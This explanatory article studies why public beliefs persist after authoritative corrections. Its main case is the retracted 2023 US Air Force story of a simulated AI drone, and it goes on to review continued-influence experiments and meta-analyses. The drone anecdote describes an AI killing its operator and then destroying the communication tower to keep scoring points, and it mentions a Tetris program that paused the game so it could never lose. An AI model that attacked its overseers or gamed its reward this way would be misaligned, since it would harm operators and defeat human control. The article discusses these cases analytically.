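# Persistence of public beliefs about AI after authoritative corrections

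## What does it mean for a belief to outlive its correction?

People often go on believing a claim, or reasoning from it, after its source has withdrawn it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they measure it by comparing the reasoning of people who heard the claim and then its correction with that of people who never heard the claim. Political scientists have found something similar in voters' reactions to false accusations, and researchers who study scientific publishing have found it in papers that keep citing retracted work.

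An authoritative correction is a public statement, by a claim's original source or a body with recognised responsibility for the subject, that the claim was wrong or is out of date. Governments, armed forces and AI companies now make many claims about what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are, and whether they might be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Some of those claims will turn out to be wrong. It is hard to say whether the public would accept the corrections, because most of the research concerns health and politics, and there is little direct evidence about AI. An episode from the summer of 2023 provides one concrete example.

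### The Air Force drone story

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. He described training an AI-enabled drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying a site, but a human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused. So, Hamilton said, "It killed the operator". He said the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

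The Society put a summary of the conference online on 26 May, with three paragraphs on Hamilton's talk. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI...*, the mainstream press mostly missed it until 31 May, when social media users began posting screenshots. Many of the screenshots left out that the events took place in a simulation. A day later the story was in news outlets around the world. Channel 4 collected some of the headlines, including Vice's "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

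The correction came on 2 June, in two versions that differ slightly over who was to blame. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had conducted any such simulations. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," she said in a statement carried by Air Force Times. She added that the colonel's comments were probably "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", which puts some of the blame on the people who reported them. Hamilton took the blame himself in a note that the Society added to its summary. He admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a "hypothetical 'thought experiment' from outside the military". He said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

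Fact-checkers accepted the correction. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation...*, rated the story false for PolitiFact. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators...* (2023) was a little more careful. It could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, and had no details of the thought experiment's origin, but concluded that no evidence for the original account remained once its source had backed away from it.

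None of these accounts measured how many people went on believing the story. Sandboxx wrote a few weeks later that people had mostly ignored the correction while the original story went on drawing traffic, but it gave no figures. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga...* (2023) that the quick retractions had helped, but that "the damage was done". Both are informed impressions. Measuring belief would have required asking a sample of the public whether they had heard the story, whether they had heard the denial, and what they now believed.

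The claim stayed in circulation. In May 2026, the technology site TweakTown still had an article online with the headline *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*. The article mentions the simulation and quotes the Air Force's denial, but a reader who saw only the headline would believe that an official had really been killed, which Hamilton had never claimed.

### Belief, inference and attitude

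Someone who read about the drone in June 2023 might have formed the factual belief that the Air Force ran a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator. They might have inferred something more general from it, such as that military AI turns on its users. They might also have formed an attitude, such as unease about armed drones or a lower opinion of the Air Force. Any of these can persist without the others.

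The corrections of 2 June withdrew only the factual belief. Hamilton deliberately defended the inference by calling the outcome plausible. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* similarly argued that the denial missed the point, because a rogue drone remained a plausible result of the way the US military was developing its weapons. Others with relevant expertise disagreed. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. He said that systems that learn by trial and error from a score do surprising things, but usually because they take their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring, and rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. He gave the example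 of a Tetris program that learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. These judgements were all about the systems of 2023.

So if a July 2023 poll had found that many Americans feared rogue military drones, it would have been weak evidence that the correction had failed. Some of those people would have feared rogue drones anyway, and others could point to Hamilton's own statement that the fear was reasonable.

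Experiments outside AI suggest that the factual belief is the easiest of the three to undo. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) gave 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a story about a politician running for re-election. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and another later said no bribery had occurred. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the bribe rose by about eight points after the accusation and returned to roughly its starting level after the correction, whichever party the politician belonged to. The correction had only a small rise to undo, so this is a fairly weak test, but it shows that a corrected factual belief can return to baseline, even on a political subject.

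The questions in that experiment concerned the bribe and the reliability of the prosecutors. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) also asked what people had concluded about the accused. In their first study, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced what readers had inferred about the person's character and likely behaviour. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults and several formats of correction, showed the same pattern. Their explanation is that a correction removes the evidence for an inference but usually does not address the inference itself. A reader can consistently accept that someone did not commit a particular fraud and still think them dishonest, just as a reader can accept that the Air Force never ran that simulation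 and still believe that military AI turns on its users.

Attitudes can persist even after people accept a correction. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to shape attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction followed immediately. Thorson's earlier dissertation (2013), on which the article is based, found that the effect remained when people fully believed the correction. A survey that asked only whether the reported event happened would not have detected this effect.

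According to VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026), Van Huijstee's dissertation found that negative misinformation, such as a false accusation, appeared harder to correct than positive misinformation. If the same were true of beliefs about AI, a mistaken official warning would be harder to undo than a mistaken reassurance. That is far from certain, because the experiments described here dealt with accusations against people and other political information, not claims about AI systems.

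### Three kinds of correction

The drone story is an unusually simple case because the event Hamilton described never happened, so the correction withdrew a claim that was never true. Such withdrawals have a clear standard of success, which is that people should end up believing what they would have believed if they had never heard the claim. Laboratory studies measure continued influence by making this comparison, which is why withdrawals are the easiest corrections to study.

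Many official corrections revise an estimate that was reasonable when officials made it. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Within days, further observations brought the figure down to almost nothing. A person who still believes the 3 per cent figure is out of date, but a person who concludes that NASA got it wrong has made a different and arguably worse mistake, because NASA was right to change its estimate when new data came in. Claims about AI capabilities often change in the same way. A laboratory may truthfully report that a model cannot complete some task, then find six months later that the same model can do it with better tools.

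Officials also reverse judgements made under uncertainty. Early in 2020, US health officials advised healthy people not to wear face masks, then recommended masks in April. The evidence had shifted somewhat, but officials had also reweighed the risks on either side, including the risk of a shortage for hospital staff. It is much less clear what counts as a successful correction in such a case. Someone who watched the reversal has learned that the question was close enough for the experts to change their minds, and may reasonably be less confident in the new advice than someone who heard only that advice. A researcher who compared the two would find a gap in confidence and might call it continued influence, even though part of it is a reasonable response to the reversal.

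All of these can appear in a headline as "officials admit they were wrong". If people mistake a revision or a reversal for the withdrawal of a falsehood, they may trust the source less than the source deserves, and an institution that expects this has a reason to delay correcting itself.

Sentience does not fit any of the three neatly. Suppose a company announces that its AI system is not sentient, and two years later announces that it might be. The second announcement withdraws a false claim only if the first was false, and no accepted test can show that. The case is also not much like NASA's revision, because astronomers agree on how a new observation should change the odds of an impact, while researchers disagree about which observations of an AI system are relevant to sentience. A system that learned to write from human text may describe feelings whether or not it has any.

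A company's change of position on AI sentience would most resemble the reversal of a judgement under uncertainty, as happened with advice on masks. The company could decide to treat its systems as possible subjects of suffering because it now gives more weight to the harm of being wrong, without having learned anything new about them. But later studies can show whether the old or the new mask advice was better, while nobody knows what study could do this for sentience. Surveys can therefore show whether people's beliefs about AI sentience follow what experts and companies say, but not whether those beliefs have become more accurate. A person who sticks with the company's first announcement may turn out to have been right.

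### When keeping the belief is reasonable

Even when a claim is plainly withdrawn, some people who still partly believe it are not making a mistake. How much a denial should change someone's mind depends on how likely the denial would have been if the claim were true.

In an invented example, two readers hear Hamilton's account and both put the chance that the test took place at 60 per cent. Both think there is a 95 per cent chance that the Air Force would deny the test if it never happened. If it did happen, the more trusting reader puts the chance of a denial at 10 per cent, and the distrustful reader puts it at 90. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds of 60 to 40 by 10/95 for the trusting reader and by 90/95 for the distrustful one. After the denial, the trusting reader's estimate falls to about 14 per cent and the distrustful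 reader's to about 59. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting assumptions. Repeating the denial would do little to change the distrustful reader's mind, but good evidence about the Air Force's honesty might change it a lot.

Hamilton's retraction ought to count for more, since he was the only source of the story. But he was also a serving officer, so his retraction and the Air Force's denial were not independent. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch argue more generally, in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2019), that whether it is irrational to keep using a corrected claim depends on how reliable the sources are and whether one depends on the other. In *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch found that many participants accepted assumptions under which some persistence is rational, but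 very few could carry out the full calculation.

Both kinds of doubt appeared in the coverage of the drone. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* raised the possibility that the test had happened and the government was hiding it, then said there was no evidence for this. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* raised a more modest doubt, that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at a base in Florida. This was a fair reason to question Stefanek's denial, but it became much weaker when Hamilton, who worked at the base, also said the test had not happened.

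A person may also have other evidence. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that a Russian drone under full AI control killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. Anyone who concluded from a false story in 2023 that military AI is dangerous now has a much better reason to think so. The attack is not evidence that such weapons turn on their own operators, though, so someone who still believes that needs a different reason.

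## How much influence does corrected information keep?

Most of what psychologists know about the continued influence effect comes from experiments in which researchers include a claim in a story, withdraw it before the story ends, and then count how often people mention it when explaining what happened. The experiments concern fires, crimes, health and politics, not AI.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known story describes a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) used it in *Editing episodic memory following the identification of error*, and Johnson and Seifert (1994) developed it in *Sources of the continued influence effect*. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran Johnson and Seifert's version online with 78 Americans.

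In the online version, participants read 15 short messages about the fire, one at a time, and could not go back. The sixth message implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had contributed to the fire. In the thirteenth, a police investigator told some participants that there had been no paint or gas. Others read instead that the injured firefighters had left hospital. Another group read the correction and then a message that blamed arson.

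Participants then answered six questions that required inferences, such as why the fire had spread so quickly or what might have caused the fumes. Two coders scored each answer 1 if it blamed the paint or gas and 0 if it did not, for a total between 0 and 6. An answer that mentioned "a lot of flammable things in the shop" scored 0 because it named neither. Six more questions tested memory for plain facts, such as the firm's line of business, and two asked what the investigator's message had said. Those last two let researchers distinguish participants who had missed the correction from those who remembered it and used the claim anyway.

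People can remember a correction and still use the claim it corrected. In Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's experiment, about 30 per cent of participants went on using the claim, and 97 per cent of those people correctly recalled the correction. Johnson and Seifert found that over 90 per cent of their participants referred to the flammable materials at least once in their answers, though this is a lenient measure.

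Neither percentage measures continued influence by itself. The story includes explosions and toxic fumes, so some people would probably guess that gas cylinders were involved even if no message had mentioned them. To find out how much the claim contributed, researchers need to compare three groups: people who never heard the claim, people who heard it without a correction, and people who heard both the claim and the correction.

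Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average inference score is 2 in the never-told group, 8 in the uncorrected group and 4 in the corrected group. Hearing the claim raised the score by 6 points (8 − 2). The correction removed 4 of those points (8 − 4), leaving 2 (4 − 2), or one third of the claim's effect. Researchers call the 4-point reduction the correction effect and the remaining 2 points the continued influence effect, also known as misinformation persistence.

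Many experiments measure only one of these. Connor Desai and Reimers's experiment with 78 Americans had no group that was never told the claim, so its results show that corrected participants mentioned paint and gas less often than uncorrected ones, but not how much of the claim's influence was left. In the invented example, a researcher with only the 8 and the 4 would report that the correction worked, while a researcher with only the 4 and the 2 would report that it had not fully worked on the same people.

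### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Since the experiments use different scales, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. They call the result d. If the standard deviation in the invented example were 4 points, the correction effect would be d = 1 and the continued influence effect d = 0.5. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

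*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples. These came from 20 experiments in only eight research reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. Most of the experiments used invented news, such as the warehouse fire, robberies and a traffic accident, and some used political claims. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies to measure how much influence misinformation keeps after a correction. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a larger analysis of claims about science, including vaccines and climate change, and later revised its figures after rechecking their calculations.

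| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Correction effect (corrected against uncorrected) | Continued influence (corrected against never told) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | 52 samples, 6,878 people, mostly invented news | d = 1.14 to 1.33 | d = 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019 | 32 studies, 6,527 people | – | d = about 0.10 (r = −.05) |
| Chan and Albarracín, 2023, revised figures | 245 effect sizes from 75 reports, science claims | d = 0.39 | d = 0.34 |

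Walter and Tukachinsky reported their result as a correlation, which converts to a d of about 0.10. All three teams found that some influence survived, but their estimates vary widely. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.75 means that about 77 per cent of corrected people score above the average for people who never heard the claim. A d of 0.34 means 63 per cent, and a d of 0.10 means 54 per cent. If the claim had no remaining influence, the figure would be 50 per cent.

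The share of the claim's effect that survives correction varies less, at least in the two analyses that allow a calculation. It is between a quarter and a half in Chan and colleagues' analysis, depending on which figures are used, and a little under half in the revised figures for science claims. These are rough estimates because the two effects being compared often come from different experiments. Only 28 per cent of the experiments in the science analysis measured both.

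### The meta-analysis that seemed to show corrections fail

The 2023 analysis became known for reporting in its abstract that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation "were, on average, not successful" (d = 0.19). The revised figure is 0.11 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), which is also not distinguishable from zero. A reader could easily conclude from these results that corrections do nothing.

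But Chan and Albarracín got this number by pooling both effects, counting correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative. In the invented example, this would be like averaging +4 and −2. If the corrected group had scored 5 instead of 4, the correction would have removed half of the claim's effect, and the average of +3 and −3 would have been zero.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made a similar objection in the journal that had published the analysis. By their count, 18 of 52 papers citing it used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect.

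In a published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) counted only six such papers and said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect. They gave several reasons for pooling, including that few experiments measure both effects, so pooling let them use far more data. Another reason was that publication bias seems to run in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections may leave ineffective ones unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out experiments in which little persisted. Chan and Albarracín argue that combining the two kinds of result gives a less biased picture than the correction effect alone.

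The critics are right about the headline. A zero on this scale means that a correction was half successful, which few readers would guess from "not successful". *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that whether the pooled figure differs from zero also depends on the statistical method. This matters much less once it is clear what the figure measures.

The point about publication bias is sound, though, and applies to the 2017 figures too. If experiments with little persistence tend to stay unpublished, the true continued influence effect is probably smaller than 0.75 to 1.06. Simmons advises against citing even the separate averages, because the experiments behind them differ so much. That seems too strict when a rough idea of the effect's size is enough, but the differences are a good reason not to take the second decimal place seriously.

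### Why the averages differ

The correction effect was about three times as large in the 2017 analysis as in the science analysis, most likely because the two covered different types of claim. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much larger effect on misinformation invented by researchers (r = .48) than on real-world misinformation (r = .14). Those correlations convert to d values of about 1.09 and 0.28, close to the figures for Chan and colleagues' mostly invented news and for the science claims, respectively.

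It is harder to explain why Chan and colleagues found so much more continued influence than Walter and Tukachinsky did. Publication bias may have inflated the 2017 figure, which draws on only eight research reports. The comparison group may also matter. If a study uses a myth already in circulation, people in the never-told group may half believe it, and a correction can leave people better informed than that group. A few results of this kind would pull the average towards zero. The comparison-group explanation is a guess, and it may not account for much of the gap.

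Researchers have also looked for features of a claim, correction or audience that go with larger or smaller effects. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Chan and colleagues found that claims persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons for believing them. In the science analysis, corrections did better when they were detailed, when people were likely to know both sides of the issue already, and when the issue was not politically polarised.

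These findings give opposing predictions for official statements. Officials are usually considered credible, and the media may repeat their claims many times before anyone corrects them, so corrections should be weaker. But the same officials can withdraw the claim themselves, which should make the correction stronger. The Air Force drone story had all of these features. There is no reliable way to estimate their combined effect, because the evidence for each one comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways.

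In the science analysis, corrections were more successful when the belief concerned a negative topic, but Van Huijstee's dissertation suggested the opposite. It is therefore unclear whether a mistaken warning about AI would be harder to undo than a mistaken reassurance.

### Claims about people, and older audiences

Continued influence is less dependable when the claim is about a person. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 Americans in each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, then rated how likeable he was and answered inference questions. Most of the statements were neutral, but one was damning. Depending on the experiment, John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. Some participants later read a retraction of the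 damning statement, while a comparison group never saw that statement at all.

All three accusations made John less likeable when nobody retracted them. After a retraction, the accusations about the affair and the tree had no detectable effect, but the accusation that he kicked a dog still did. It lowered his likeability by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale without a retraction and by 0.3 of a point with one, so about a fifth of the effect remained. The inference questions showed the same pattern, with about an eighth of the effect remaining.

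Together, the three experiments were inconclusive. The average effect was not distinguishable from zero, but the researchers could not rule out a small effect. They suggest the true effect may be so small that experiments of the usual size would detect it only sometimes.

This result is in tension with Thorson's finding that attitudes towards politicians outlast a correction. Mickelberg and colleagues point out that Thorson saw the effect only when the politician belonged to the party the participant opposed. An accusation may keep more influence after a correction when it fits what people already think of the accused, and participants had no earlier opinion of John. Many people do, however, already have views about AI companies and air forces.

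The evidence on age is also mixed. *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) reports results from two groups who read about an event and then a retraction of its supposed cause. Among 259 online participants aged 21 to 79, age made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for how well they had taken in the material. Among 143 in-person participants aged 56 to 92, retractions were less effective for the oldest.

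The two groups differed in both age range and setting, so it is hard to say which explains the contrast. People in their seventies who sign up for online experiments may also not be typical of their age. Adjusting for how well people took in the material makes sense for a psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of age on reasoning, but a public body correcting a claim also needs to reach the people who took in less of it. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky used real myths instead of an invented event in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, and found that people over 65 were worse at holding on to a corrected belief over time.

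### From invented news to public belief

The warehouse fire differs from a public controversy. Participants had no prior opinion about the fire and no stake in its cause. They heard the claim once, a few minutes before the correction, and the researchers made sure everyone in the corrected group received the correction. People may form their beliefs about vaccines or AI from many sources over several years.

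Corrected information can keep some influence even when it doesn't come from a news story. *Retractions*, a paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, describes an adapted version of a standard economics experiment on how people update their beliefs. Participants changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after equivalent new information, and their beliefs did not fully return to where they would have been without the retracted information. This is still a laboratory result, but it makes it less likely that continued influence is only a by-product of how people read stories.

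In the science analysis, both the correction effect and the continued influence effect were well below the 2017 figures. So although corrections work less well on real-world claims, this does not imply that more influence survives outside the laboratory. One possible explanation is that a single exposure to a familiar claim does not change people's beliefs much, so a correction has less to undo.

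The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions but doesn't eliminate them, and that it appears to work in real-world settings and across cultures. It cites research that found fact-checks effective in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

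Studies outside the laboratory usually lack a comparison group that never heard the claim. Almost everyone has heard the claim that vaccines cause autism, so researchers can test whether a correction changes people's beliefs, but they can't test what those people would have believed if the claim had never spread. Many people never heard the drone story, but they probably follow AI news less closely than those who did, and may have had different views about AI anyway. Surveying the same people before and after the story spread would have come closer to the laboratory comparison, but the first round would have had to take place before Hamilton spoke.

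## Why do people go on using a claim they know was withdrawn?

In Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's warehouse fire experiment, nearly everyone who went on using the withdrawn claim could recall the correction, so forgetting cannot fully explain why they used it. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations, which make different predictions. The experiments that test them use invented accidents, frauds and politicians, along with some health claims, so applying their results to AI requires inference.

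### What each explanation predicts

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow proposed what psychologists now call the model-updating account. As people follow a story, they build a mental picture of the event, known as a situation model, from what they read and infer. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the fumes, the explosions and the speed of the fire. Without them, the reader has no explanation for the fire. According to this account, people keep the withdrawn cause because they prefer a complete but partly wrong picture to an accurate one with a gap. A claim should therefore keep more influence when it explained a lot, and less when the correction supplies another cause.

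According to the retrieval account, the problem arises later, when someone has to answer a question. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the claim and its correction as memories that compete for activation. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. Someone who sees a headline about military drones may think at once of the dead operator without recalling the Air Force's denial. If this is right, the claim's influence should grow as people forget the correction and mostly disappear among people who remember it.

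Van Huijstee and colleagues propose that people keep using a withdrawn claim because the correction doesn't change the conclusions they have already drawn from it. On this "inference account", a correction should reduce belief in the claim more than belief in those conclusions, even among people who remember and accept the correction.

The simplest possibility is that people remember the correction but don't believe it. In that case, the claim should keep its influence mainly among people who disbelieve the correction.

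### How much is forgetting?

*Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for the retrieval account. In the study, 612 Americans rated 32 statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Half the statements were false, such as the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two thirds of the participants then read explanations of which statements were false and which were true. Everyone rated the statements again immediately afterward and a month later. Those who had read the explanations also tried to remember whether the researchers had called each statement true or false.

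Participants believed 12 per cent of the false statements immediately after the corrections and 27 per cent a month later. The share they believed while correctly remembering the correction barely changed, from 7 per cent to 6. The share they believed while wrongly remembering that the researchers had called them true rose from 4 per cent to 16, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the overall rise. The rest came from cases in which participants were unsure what the researchers had told them.

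The researchers also calculated how much of the belief that each person had lost came back:

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p, i and d are the person's average belief in the false statements before the corrections, immediately afterwards and a month later, and b is the share of the lost belief that had returned by then. Someone who went from 7 to 2 and back up to 4 would have regained two of the five lost points, so b would be 0.4. Memory at one month accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in b, after adjusting for measurement error.

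That figure may exaggerate the role of memory, since people who can't remember whether the researchers called a statement true or false might guess "true" because they believe it. Even so, forgetting seems to explain much of the pattern over the month. On the day of the correction, by contrast, people remembered the correction for 60 per cent of the false statements they still believed.

*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effect disappears when people remember everything. American participants read short biographies of 27 fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For a third of the candidates, the posts were an accusation of misconduct and a refutation from a reputable news source. For another third, they were an accusation followed by a neutral post,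 and for the rest, they were two neutral posts. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each candidate.

Participants rated candidates with a refuted accusation lower than candidates whom nobody had accused. The difference was d = 0.56 in the first experiment, with 437 people, and d = 0.50 in the second, with 517. It was about half that size after half an hour, and no smaller after two days. Each participant rated both kinds of candidate, so these values are not directly comparable with those from experiments that compare separate groups. The difference remained, with d between 0.30 and 0.41, when the analysis included only cases in which a participant could later identify exactly which posts they had seen. Participants also chose which of two candidates to vote for. With the same restriction, the effect on their votes remained in the first experiment but was not distinguishable from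 zero in the second, where only 49 people remembered enough after two days to be included.

Forgetting explains much of why a corrected belief returns over weeks, but not why an accusation still affects people who remember its refutation.

### Is the claim filling a gap?

Earlier support for the model-updating account was indirect, because nobody had measured people's situation models. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an attempt to measure them in 435 people in the UK, aged 18 to 32. Participants read that a waterworks had stopped taking water from a river because of dead fish. One named source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Another later said there was no evidence against the company and that its factory met all standards.

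Each source was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of getting things wrong. Half the participants learned which just before reading the source's statement. The other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about the story. If people judge a claim as they add it to their picture of events, learning about the source afterwards should make no difference. If the influence arises when people search their memories, the description should matter in both groups, because everyone had it long before the final test.

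The researchers measured the situation models by asking nine questions, on topics such as health risks and possible legal consequences, after the accusation and again after the retraction. Forty-five minutes later, participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as that the company should take responsibility.

Among people who knew about the sources in advance, agreement with the accusation was higher when a journalist had made it (a standardised effect of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship) and lower when a journalist had made the retraction (−0.32). Among those who learned about the sources afterwards, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. In both groups, the more the accusation remained part of a person's understanding of events after the retraction, the more they agreed with it at the end.

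These results suggest that much of a withdrawn claim's influence depends on what people do with the claim and its correction when they first read them. The results fit less well with the idea that situation models explain all of that influence. Only about a quarter of the effect of the retractor's credibility passed through the measured situation model (−0.08 of −0.32). The rest affected the final answers in some other way, possibly through a separate memory of who made the retraction. Among people who knew the sources in advance, the situation model from before the retraction predicted the final answers about as well as the one from after it.

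Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a new version of the picture and left the old one available. They say the retrieval account can't explain this either. But if both versions are available in memory and affect the answer, that sounds much like the competition the retrieval account describes, so the accounts may be more similar than the debate implies.

The experiment also didn't vary the gap, since no group received an alternative cause for the dead fish and everyone read both the accusation and the retraction. It therefore supports the claim that people only partly revise their picture of an event, but it doesn't show that they do so because a gap would bother them. Hey and colleagues review older experiments that provide evidence on that point. In those, a claim kept more influence when it was central to explaining the event and less when the correction offered another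 cause. Even then, some influence often remained.

The gap could also help explain why Sanna and colleagues' participants returned to their starting beliefs about a politician's alleged bribe. The bribe didn't explain any other event, so a reader could stop believing in it without leaving anything unexplained. But Cohen and colleagues' refutations explained how each accusation had come about, through a misunderstanding or a deliberate fabrication, and the candidates still lost support. A missing cause seems a better explanation for persistent beliefs about events than for persistent attitudes towards people.

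### Using a claim without believing it

*To be continued* reports six experiments in which 1,446 participants frequently relied on misinformation even when they recognised it as misleading. When asked why, they said it was relevant and explained things. Neither warning participants in advance nor varying the credibility of the sources changed this pattern.

The paper proposes that people balance mental effort against uncertainty. Uncertainty, which the paper measures as entropy, is low when one explanation stands out and high when several seem equally likely. A withdrawn claim that explains everything keeps uncertainty low with little effort, while giving it up means thinking of alternatives. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it to explain these results, so the results are not an independent test of it. People also don't always know why they gave an answer.

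Participants may also just be trying to be helpful. Someone asked what might have caused toxic fumes in a warehouse has been given only one possible cause, and may repeat it without believing it. Consistent with this, after the researchers debriefed participants, reliance on the claim fell most among those who had already identified it as misleading. If those people had been holding on to a belief, they should have been among the hardest to persuade. Some of what laboratories record as continued influence may therefore be a reasonable attempt to answer an odd question.

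Someone explaining how an AI system might pursue the wrong goal could likewise describe Hamilton's drone, knowing that it was hypothetical. A researcher counting mentions of the drone would record this as continued influence, even though the person has no false belief.

### Conclusions that outlast the claim

The inference account concerns people who accept the correction. Their conclusions may be consistent with the correction but still unjustified. For example, suppose a reader's only evidence that someone is dishonest was a news article about a fraud. After the correction, the reader can still think the person is dishonest without contradicting it, but they should return to the opinion they held before reading the article.

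A better explanation of the facts may not be enough to remove the conclusions people inferred from a claim. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, Van Huijstee's dissertation, reports that corrections, especially strong ones that explained the facts, reduced belief in a claim more than they reduced the negative attitudes it had produced. People may therefore need a correction that addresses the conclusion directly, which would be hard to write if the conclusion might be true.

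It is less clear whether people reason their way to these attitudes or feel them. Cohen and colleagues speculate that emotion plays a part. After two days, their participants remembered accusations, but not refutations, better than matched neutral posts. People who said they trust their intuitions also marked down wrongly accused candidates more in their immediate ratings, though the correlations were modest (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second). Neither result measures emotion directly. Thorson concluded from her experiments on political attitudes that the lingering effect could arise automatically or through deliberation. A voter might feel a vague distaste for a politician whose name once appeared next to the word "bribery", or might decide that politicians who attract accusations are usually hiding something.

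Cohen and colleagues' result is also relevant to the conflict between Thorson's findings about politicians and Mickelberg and colleagues' findings about John. Cohen and colleagues' candidates showed few signs of party affiliation, yet the effect appeared in both experiments, so partisan hostility can't be necessary for it. The findings may differ because Mickelberg and colleagues' participants read many statements about one man, while Cohen and colleagues' read only two posts about each candidate and had less opportunity to revise each impression.

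The inference account doesn't by itself explain why negative claims seem to persist more than positive ones. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, negative misinformation still affected attitudes after a correction, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections reduced both effects by the same amount, but the negative claims had changed attitudes more to begin with, so more of their effect remained. This is one study of health claims, and the researchers had expected both kinds of misinformation to keep affecting attitudes.

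### Disbelief, and when it is rational

Some people don't believe the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) in which participants read about a minibus accident. They first read that the passengers were elderly and later that they were not. Of the participants who remembered the correction, over 40 per cent did not believe it. Those people used the original claim about as often as people who had received no correction.

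Readers may reject even a bland correction in an invented story because the story contains two incompatible reports and they may have no particular reason to prefer the later one. Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch object that other explanations of a withdrawn claim's continued influence tacitly treat it as a bias, although it can be rational if people weigh how reliable the sources are. Their Bayesian model includes the claim, the reliability of each source, and the fact that whoever makes the correction already knows about the claim.

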